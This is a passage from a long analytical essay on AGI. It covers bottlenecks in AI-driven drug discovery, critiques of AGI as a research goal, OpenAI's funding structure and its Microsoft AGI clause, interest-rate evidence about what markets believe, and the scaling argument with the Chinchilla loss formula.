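After that, more intelligence helps less, because researchers have to test the drug on cells and animals, and animal experiments can take months or more. Hassabis hopes to replace some of this testing with a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts how a real cell will respond. But there is too little drug data to train such a model easily.

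Trials on people are slower still. Amodei argues that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work, and better drugs could indeed have much smaller trials. In a simple trial that compares two groups, each group needs about 16/*d*² patients to give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug, with *d* = 0.2, needs about 400 patients in each group, while a strong one, with *d* = 0.8, needs only 25.

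However well a drug works, researchers need to test it on about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. A strong effect also doesn't always show up sooner. Amodei points out that regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and suggests that about a year per drug is realistic when something works really well. But vaccine trials get results quickly in a pandemic because many of the volunteers are soon exposed to the virus. To test a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to give it to healthy people years before they would have become ill, then wait to see whether they do.

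Finally, a regulator examines the evidence and the company manufactures the drug. AI can help write the application and improve the chemistry, but it takes time to build a factory and show that every batch is the same.

Suppose finding and refining the molecule takes four of the ten years, and everything after that takes six. An AI that did the first part in a month would reduce the total to about six years, and no further improvement in design speed could get it below six. A lower failure rate would make more difference. If better design raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many drugs, even if each trial took as long as before.

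Only trials on people can show whether AI raises the success rate that much, and Isomorphic had not started any by late November 2026, when the drug company Merck began working with it, according to WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026). Isomorphic planned to apply for permission to run its first by the end of that year. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment and positive results in laboratory and animal research on cancer and immune diseases. These results are good evidence that AI can greatly shorten the design of a drug, but hardly any evidence about how soon it will cure people.

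### What Amodei has changed since 2024

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a companion essay about risks published in January, describes the 2024 essay as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the dangers of AI. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely to arrive if the scaling laws held for another year or two. He also complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI, a problem that more capable AI would not obviously solve.

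*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. This promise is usually used to argue for faster development, but Amodei, who has made it most fully, no longer treats it as decisive and wants companies to improve their models more slowly. He thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. If he is right about medicine, the delay would also mean that some people die of diseases that a faster programme would have cured in time.

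TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, in a November video for prospective Anthropic shareholders, that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. This is a bolder claim than the one in his 2024 essay, where he thought that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very difficult to reverse. The earlier timeline also began only when powerful AI arrived, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) notes. In June he estimated that this would happen in 2027 or 2028, so the original five to ten years would end between 2032 and 2038. The new claim is easier to check because its deadline is late 2036, regardless of when powerful AI arrives.

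Dave Ricks, the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, called the vision appealing but unlikely. IT之家's *礼来CEO回应“AI十年内攻克癌症* (2026) reports that Ricks expects steady, gradual progress because there are large gaps in knowledge of biology and randomised trials remain the bottleneck. Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that other drug executives and doctors made the same point about trials and approval. Neither Ricks, who sells medicines, nor Amodei, who was selling shares, is a neutral judge, but the time drug trials take supports Ricks's view. Ten years leaves room for only one or two rounds of long trials, and a disease does not become a thing of the past until nearly everyone who needs the treatment has had it.

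Amodei has made some of these concessions himself. In August he wrote that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, and that "AI will cure cancer" had become a cliché that most people found deceptive (Constantin, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, 2026). After Anthropic's shares began trading, he said that "all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials would take time (Open Magazine, *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*).

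### Climate change and the charge of solutionism

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has made a similar promise about climate change. According to the AI Now Institute, he argued in 2025 that people are not set up to coordinate well enough to solve the problem. He concluded that the world should build data centres faster, despite the energy they use, because AGI has the best chance of solving it in the long run.

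The institute calls this solutionism, treating a social or political problem as if a technical fix would settle it. It adds that people who offered technical fixes in the past had to show how their technology would solve the problem, whereas with AGI they can leave the machine to work that out. The promise of AGI can then take priority over all other solutions and even become a reason to abandon them. For instance, a government that expects AGI to make the great discoveries soon might wonder why it should pay for science at all.

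Amodei makes a better case than Schmidt on climate. He expects AI to improve clean energy and other technologies, making it much cheaper to cut emissions and removing many of the objections, though he agrees that technology is not the only obstacle. This could work for electricity. If clean power costs less than coal, countries will switch out of self-interest, without a treaty. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air is different, because whoever pays for it bears the whole cost while everybody shares the benefit. Somebody still has to persuade countries to pay, and Schmidt's premise was that people are bad at this. Data centres also use energy now, whether or not AGI arrives.

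The charge of solutionism is therefore fair to Schmidt's argument, at least as the institute reports it. It is much less fair to Amodei's argument about medicine, because he explains how AI would speed up research and what would get in the way. It is somewhat fair to his idea that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could help poor countries grow as fast as East Asia did, because governments already get plenty of advice from economists and often have political reasons for ignoring it.

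The AI Now Institute also worries about who counts as an expert. It cites an automated laboratory whose developers reported in *Nature* that it had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work. People who know how to build or use AI may miss mistakes that a specialist would notice, and people who expect AGI to master every subject may see less need to consult specialists.

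Even real cures might not win the public's trust. When Amodei wrote that only real breakthroughs would win it, an OpenAI employee replied that the drug industry constantly produces advances and is still one of the least trusted industries. People also care about prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power.

### Six traps in choosing a research goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue against AGI as a research goal because, they say, talk of AGI worsens six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals. Four of these traps would arise with almost any vague and popular goal.

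One of these is the *illusion of consensus*, in which a shared word makes people seem to agree on aims. OpenAI's two thresholds for AGI, one about work and the other reportedly about profits, show how much those aims can differ. "Fairness" is just as contested, but researchers know its mathematical definitions conflict, so they have to say which one they mean.

*Supercharging bad science* is the trap of making claims too vague to test. In one example, researchers reported that a model could connect objects with their visual context, and presented this as evidence of "imagination". Nobody could refute the claim without first deciding what imagination is and how to measure it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also complain that researchers present interesting patterns they found while exploring their data as the results of planned tests. A vague goal makes this easier, because almost any result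 can count as progress.

The trap of *presuming value-neutrality* is treating a choice about values as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of "universal intelligence", a proposed mathematical measure meant to apply to any system. People still have to decide which abilities are worth having, just as they have to decide what counts as good health.

In the *goal lottery*, luck or money makes a goal more popular than its merits justify. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while the industry invested heavily in expert systems. The same thing happens today when researchers compete for the top score on a benchmark that is a poor guide to how a model performs in use. The neural network example is awkward for critics of AGI, however, because AGI was once unfashionable too, and a rule against following fashion would have protected it then.

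*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) supports the view that much of the trouble comes from vagueness. It uses "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that nobody can check them now, which helps them keep attracting money and attention. Promoters of a technology with vague uses can survive a disappointment by changing the promise, much more easily than the makers of a product with one definite use. This applies to any sufficiently vague technology, but less to a forecast with a date, such as Amodei's latest one.

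The other two traps are more specific to AGI. *Generality debt* means relying on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it, but there are no standard test conditions for a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment. Researchers also use "general" in at least eight senses, such as handling many tasks, handling many kinds of data, or coping with data unlike those used in training. A goal such as curing malaria does not have this problem, though it may be hard to reach.

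*Normalized exclusion* means leaving the people affected, and experts from other fields, out of the choice of goals. Image-recognition systems from several large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the fault was still occurring more than eight years after people first noticed it. Such failures in ordinary products have little to do with AGI, but AGI adds to the problem because a system meant to replace experts in every field makes it seem less important to consult them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that training the largest models takes far more compute than even the best universities have, so a few companies choose the goals. This would matter less if somebody found a way to build AI with much less compute.

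### Whether one ambitious goal helps a field

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals in much more specific terms. They also recommend pursuing many goals by many routes, dividing compute more evenly among them, and giving other disciplines, users and affected communities more say in which goals to choose.

Supporters of AGI as a research goal argue that a field benefits from one large shared ambition, and that AGI only needs a better definition. One group of researchers has proposed levels of AGI, modelled on those used for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that this avoids some of the traps, and that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest. They also accept that people sometimes need a single goal, as they may in responding to climate change. But they think a single vision for AI would crowd out other goals, and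 that the term "AGI" has attracted too much hype for a careful definition to fix. If the field must have an overall goal, they would prefer "supporting and benefiting human beings".

That alternative is at least as vague as AGI. People disagree deeply about what benefits them, and almost any company could claim to be pursuing it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that there are established ways to find out whether a technology meets the needs of patients or other users. Those methods work for a particular product and particular people, so the reply supports setting specific goals rather than replacing AGI with another general goal.

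Drug development suggests a stronger argument for generality. When a narrow tool speeds up one stage, the next stage becomes the bottleneck, and somebody has to build another tool for it. A system that could work on every stage would not have this problem, which is why Amodei insists that he is describing a virtual biologist and not a better way to analyse data. The argument works best when the stages consist mostly of thinking rather than waiting.

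Supporters and critics of AGI as a research goal can both point to AlphaFold, which about four million researchers have used. It came from a company whose founder wanted to solve intelligence before other problems, and that ambition helped attract talented people and money. But AlphaFold solved a narrow problem, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and researchers could check its predictions against shapes measured in the laboratory. The goal of AGI would not have helped them decide whether AlphaFold worked, though it may have been a good reason to start the company.

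## OpenAI and the money and attention that follow AGI

OpenAI, like DeepMind, used the ambition of building general AI to attract talent and money. Its founders wrote that ambition into public statements, a charter and commercial contracts, so we can trace the goal's influence on OpenAI and the organisation's later changes to that goal.

### From a non-profit to a capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to publish its research and to share any patents with the world. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon's cloud business and other donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders wrote about "human-level AI" and did not yet use the term AGI. They thought it was hard to predict when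 human-level AI would come within reach, and they wanted there to be a leading research institution by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. On an early mission page, when it had 60 researchers and engineers, OpenAI predicted that AGI would be "the most significant technology ever created by humans".

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it, which would be a very strange promise for an ordinary company. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. By the timelines that Amodei and Hassabis have given, that point is now close. But the charter names nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival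 is value-aligned, so the company can easily avoid keeping the promise.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the non-profit. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the new structure was meant in particular to raise more capital. OpenAI (2019) said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. It could now offer employees something like start-up shares.

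Investors could make a profit of only so much, because OpenAI capped first-round returns at 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the non-profit would own any returns beyond that. Very few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly. OpenAI told investors that, if successful, it expected to generate orders of magnitude more value than it would owe them. It hoped to work out how to make a long-term return "only once we've created safe AGI".

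In 2015 the founders argued that a good outcome for humanity required an organisation with no financial obligations, but in 2019 they used the same goal to justify taking on such obligations.

### The clause about AGI

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to pay for compute was to build a product, but that this would change its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the wording the two companies used over the years.

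This clause made the definition of AGI worth a lot of money. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI from 2019 onwards, according to Fortune (2025), yet OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. The worry was reasonable because OpenAI stood to gain from the declaration and the charter's definition, "most economically valuable work", was vague enough to argue about.

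A later agreement, made in 2023, reportedly set a more exact test for AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which came to about $100 billion. That figure came from the caps on investors' returns, so the clause would release OpenAI only once it could pay those early investors in full.

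This makes sense as a condition for repaying investors, but it is a very poor definition of AGI. A company could meet it by selling a narrow product to billions of people. A company with a machine that matched people at everything might not meet it, if several rivals had one too and competition kept profits low.

The two companies renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft took a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that qualified as AGI. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods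 would have ended at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

The panel never had to decide anything, because the companies changed the terms again six months later. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is capped. *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026) puts the share at a fifth of revenue. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company.

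Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both take the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. By then Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's AI chips. A company with several large partners, and soon perhaps public shareholders, has good reason to remove a term that makes its payments depend on a disputed scientific judgement.

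### Revenue as the new goal

The day before Microsoft's announcement, Altman published the statement of principles that mentions AGI only twice. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI focused firmly on AGI in 2018 but in 2026 treated it as one part of a wider AI rollout. The new principles also omit the promise to stop competing and help a rival. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He admits that it looks weird to buy "huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

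In June OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. Mawson reports that market watchers worried about its thin margins and continuing losses, though one research firm still valued it at around $1 trillion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors in November valued the company at two and a half times what Microsoft's stake had implied a year earlier.

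*OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) describes a memo in which Greg Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding goal before a listing in 2027. This measure counts a dollar earned this year for more than a dollar earned later. Reports at the time suggested that OpenAI's sales growth had stalled. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had also used the phrase "north star", for AGI, when they urged researchers to give up AGI as a goal. Revenue and AGI are compatible goals, because sales pay for compute, but in 2019 OpenAI meant to build AGI first and work out the returns afterwards.

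Anthropic, which has published more of its accounts, is making a similar bet. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026, covered by Fortune in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or three years of revenue if it doubled every year. The commitments therefore make sense only if Anthropic keeps growing very fast, though useful software agents could produce that growth without AGI.

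### How belief raises money and money rewards belief

Belief in AGI can help bring it about. Investors who think a company might build the most valuable technology in history will pay for years of losses. The company uses their money to buy compute and hire researchers, who build better models, which attract more investors. OpenAI described the first half of this process in 2019, when it had about 100 employees and needed billions of dollars. The best public models now come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which can spend on that scale. Without the belief in AGI, investment would probably have been much lower and progress slower.

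But money buys faster progress only while companies can keep getting more compute, and while more compute and staff keep producing better models. The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar American programme of the 1980s, as a failure even on its own terms. Fear that Japan would dominate AI had helped to justify its public funding.

Money also affects who speaks and what they say. Suppose ten equally honest researchers want to start companies, and their estimates of when AGI will arrive range from five years to fifty. Investors who want large returns soon will mostly fund those who say five years. The public then hears from the heads of well-funded companies, who are more optimistic than the ten were on average, even though nobody has lied. AI Now cites, among other examples, the start-up of Ilya Sutskever, who signed OpenAI's founding statement with Brockman.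 Investors valued the start-up at $30 billion the year after he left OpenAI.

The money and the claims about AGI have drawn attention from the press and politicians. In March 2025 the *New York Times* published pieces headlined "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming" and "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready". AI Now argues that the US government, under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, used investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in a race to AGI. In October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", the *Washington Examiner* reported.

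Most of the political attention to AI in 2026 went to subjects other than AGI. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI in the November midterm elections, but their subjects were lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. The AI industry also spent money on the elections, without clearly getting the result it wanted. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the publication Transformer, found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well.

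### Deep hype and the sales argument

Belsunces Gonçalves explains the whole process as deep hype, with a central role for venture capitalists, who fund risky young companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. These investors need a convincing story about a future market, not an early profit. A vague story can convince more of them, because each can imagine a different use for the technology. Stories about the future are also easier to produce than facts. Hype adds urgency by making investors fear missing a brief opportunity. Their money then makes the story look more credible, which attracts more investors.

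Belsunces Gonçalves calls such stories "sociotechnical fictions", meaning products of the imagination that people accept because they come from scientists and engineers. The term allows that they may come true, since they guide decisions and can help bring a technology into being. The description fits OpenAI in 2019, which sold investors a share in a technology that did not exist and had no plan for making money before the technology was built.

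Belsunces Gonçalves's account of AGI as hype would also describe a company whose promise came true, since anyone raising money for a new technology, honest or not, has to describe something that doesn't exist yet. To show that AGI is *only* hype, a critic needs separate evidence that nobody can build it soon, and Belsunces Gonçalves mostly takes that for granted. The account also fits OpenAI less well than it once did. Customers now pay for the company's models, and Brockman's memo puts early revenue ahead of distant revenue, which is nearly the opposite of a promise that nobody can check.

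AI Now argues more specifically that claims about AGI have a "market-boosting function", because they keep money flowing into ever larger models and the data centres that run them. This favours the few companies that already control the data and compute. The claims also make AI seem inevitable, since if one company does not build AGI, another supposedly will. Politicians can then treat the race as something they cannot influence, and do little about the effects of the systems people already use. AI Now thinks that warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect as promises of abundance, since both present AI as enormously powerful. Some investors may react this way, but that is not evidence for or against the warnings.

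People who gain from a claim may still be right, just as a surgeon who earns money from operations may be right that a patient needs one. But their interest affects how much others should learn from hearing the claim. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and the head of an AI company would say it is near with a probability of 95% if it were and 80% if it were not. By Bayes' rule, hearing the statement should raise the estimate only to about 23%. If the company head would say so with a probability of only 20% when AGI was not near, the estimate would rise to 54%.

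By this reasoning, Amodei's admission that AI companies had not delivered on their big promises is more informative than his video for shareholders, because it went against his interest. Another way to discount for self-interest is to check past forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. A third way is to look at people who are risking their own money and have no AI company to sell.

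### The interest-rate test

People who lend money for thirty years lose out if they badly misjudge those years. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore proposes using long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, to find out whether investors expect AI to transform the world.

The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics:

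r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, ρ (rho) is how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, somebody who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

A saver who lends a dollar gives up some consumption now for more next year. Having to wait makes next year's dollar worth less to the saver by ρ, and expecting to be richer by *g* makes it worth less by about another γ*g*. The real interest rate has to make up for both losses, or people would rather spend the money now. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 1%, the real rate is 1% + 1 × 1% = 2%, close to what Chow and colleagues saw in rich countries. If AI raised growth to 30%, the real rate would be 31%. With γ at 2, the two rates would be 3%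 and 61%.

The risk of extinction also raises interest rates. People who might not be alive next year have less reason to save, so a 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about two percentage points to the rate. Because explosive growth and extinction both push rates up, an observer can use the test without knowing which of them investors expect. Share prices are much harder to interpret, because faster growth raises future profits but also makes investors discount them more heavily, and extinction would make shares worthless.

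Chow and colleagues first made the argument when real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. To test the formula, they used bonds whose payments rise with inflation and found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster growth. Higher expected growth in surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries was also associated with higher rates. This is reasonable evidence that the formula holds for ordinary changes in growth, but none of those countries had growth close to 30%.

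Chow and colleagues use that 30% to define transformative AI that goes well, which is a far higher standard than most definitions of AGI. An investor could expect a system that meets the LEAP panel's definition by 2030, expect growth to rise to 4%, and see no reason for real rates of 31%.

The test is also much less sensitive than the formula suggests when investors are unsure. Suppose they see an 80% chance that growth stays at 1% for thirty years, and a 20% chance that it jumps to 30% after the first ten. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the price today of an inflation-adjusted dollar in thirty years is

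0.8 × e^(−0.6) + 0.2 × e^(−6.4) ≈ 0.44

The 0.6 is thirty years at 2%, and the 6.4 is ten years at 2% plus twenty years at 31%. A price of 0.44 means a yearly interest rate of about 2.7%, compared with 2% if nobody expected anything from AI and about 21% if everyone were certain of the jump. The rate stays close to 2% because a dollar is worth almost nothing to people in the future where they are extremely rich, so its price depends almost entirely on the ordinary future. A 20% chance of extinction during the thirty years gives the same 2.7%. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but poor evidence that they rule it out.

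Some economists doubt that faster growth would necessarily raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this objection. Growth makes an extra dollar less valuable if it brings more of the same goods, but new goods can keep money valuable. Someone who expects a treatment in 2045 that adds twenty healthy years to life might want to save more to afford it. Rates might also stay low if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, since growth that lifted everyone equally would leave that comparison unchanged. Neither exception would apply if people expected AI to cause human extinction.

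Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compared the present with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and judged that real interest rates in August 2026 were too low if a similar boom was coming. The earlier boom raised productivity growth from 1.7% to 3.6% a year, which is modest compared with what AI companies promise, but investors do not appear to have been expecting even that much.

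*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines changes in interest rates instead of their level. It measures how yields on US government bonds, the interest that buyers earn, moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple formula predicts that yields would rise if good news about AI made investors expect faster growth. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too.

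To test whether AI had contributed to it, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The typical forecast for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. They then compared the results with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the p-value was 0.007 for a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release and 0.04 for 30 days, so chance alone would rarely produce such a result. A stricter test gave 0.03 and 0.12. Leaving out any three releases did not change the direction of the result, but leaving out certain sets of three made it statistically insignificant. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly behaved as they did on random dates.

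Taken literally, the formula implies that good news about AI made investors less hopeful about growth. With γ at 2, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited plenty) by twice as much. Andrews and Farboodi do not insist on either interpretation, and economists have proposed other explanations in which investors expect AI to succeed.

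One depends on who gets rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Most of the gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. Households without them expect to be worse off, so they buy safe bonds as protection, which pushes yields down. Here the formula's *g* is the expected growth of the bond buyers' consumption, which can fall while the economy booms.

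Another explanation is that investors came to see US government debt as safer. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster economic growth makes the debt safer because it raises tax revenue a lot and spending only slightly. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make the debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points (1.01 elsewhere in the same article). This could explain part of what Andrews and Farboodi found. But the price of insurance against a US government default mostly did not change around the releases, whereas one would expect it to fall if investors had become much less worried about the debt.

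Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives some support to Maresca's explanation. Yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose when companies released models anyone could download. Downloadable models plausibly spread the gains from AI more widely, so fewer households would need to protect themselves against being left out.

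## The argument from scaling

People who make the argument from scaling expect more compute to keep producing better models for at least a few more years, and they think that may be long enough to reach AGI. Benjamin Todd gave one of the fullest versions in March 2025, in an article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI that matches people at most knowledge work. The argument has three premises:

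1. Four things have produced most of the recent gains: larger pretraining (the first stage of training, on text), reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and software that turns models into agents.
2. All four can keep growing at about the recent rate until about 2028.
3. If they do, AI will be able to do much of the work of researchers, including AI researchers.

Todd concluded that AGI by about 2030 was a serious possibility. He put the chance at very roughly 50%, but said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% depending on the day. In October, Todd (2026) looked back in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that all four drivers had kept working and that several of his projections for the end of 2026 had been too low.

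### The four drivers

Larger pretraining means giving a network more parameters (adjustable values), so that it can store more patterns, and more text to learn them from. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Todd estimated that the amount needed fell tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. He estimated that compute itself grew fourfold a year, so "effective" compute grew about twelvefold a year, or roughly 250,000-fold over five years. He estimated a similar gap in effective compute between GPT-2, which in 2019 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4. He expected another increase of the same size by 2028.

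Reinforcement learning, here meaning training on problems with checkable answers, works only if the model is already fairly good. If it solves a problem once in 100 tries, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of including at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, the chance is only 0.6%. This helps explain why the method did not seem to work for language models before 2023, and why better pretraining makes it more effective. OpenAI used it to make o1, which in 2024 scored about 70% on a set of doctoral-level science questions on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. Each correct solution can also serve as training data for the next model. Todd thought this kind of training could be scaled up much further, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on compute for this stage of its R1 model.

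The third driver is letting a model think for longer. A reasoning model writes out its steps before answering, so it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Every extra word uses more compute. A company can also run the same question many times and take the most common answer. If each attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 60% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 attempts will be right about 98% of the time. Voting does not help if all the attempts make the same mistake. Developers can also train a new model to immediately give the better answers that longer thinking produced, then let that model think for longer too.

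Agent software, the harness described earlier, lets a model act on its answers. Todd's example is booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A fairly small improvement in the model can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one. (The sum assumes that an agent never corrects its own errors. Agents that do can manage with less reliable steps.)

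### What the Chinchilla formula predicts

The evidence about pretraining is the most exact. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, the average prediction error per token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by the limited amount of text.

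The researchers then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so one way to spend ten times the compute is to multiply both *N* and *D* by the square root of ten, about 3.16. With 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

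L = 1.69 + 0.0564 + 0.1182 ≈ 1.865

The geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. A perfect model would reach only 18.5%.

The formula mattered at the time because it changed how companies used their compute. A rule from 2020 implied that with ten times the compute, a model should be 5.4 times as large but train on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but it had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60%.

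The formula is now history, and its constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. The original constants fitted these points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. One of the original researchers later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors when it should have added them up. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse. The corrected fit is

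L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The revised fit gives a loss of about 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.921 with ten times the compute, and it agrees with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. It puts Chinchilla 0.157 above the lowest possible loss, compared with 0.247 in the original fit. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the three original methods.

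Companies no longer follow the ratio closely. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than the ratio recommends, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The formula also leaves out the other three drivers.

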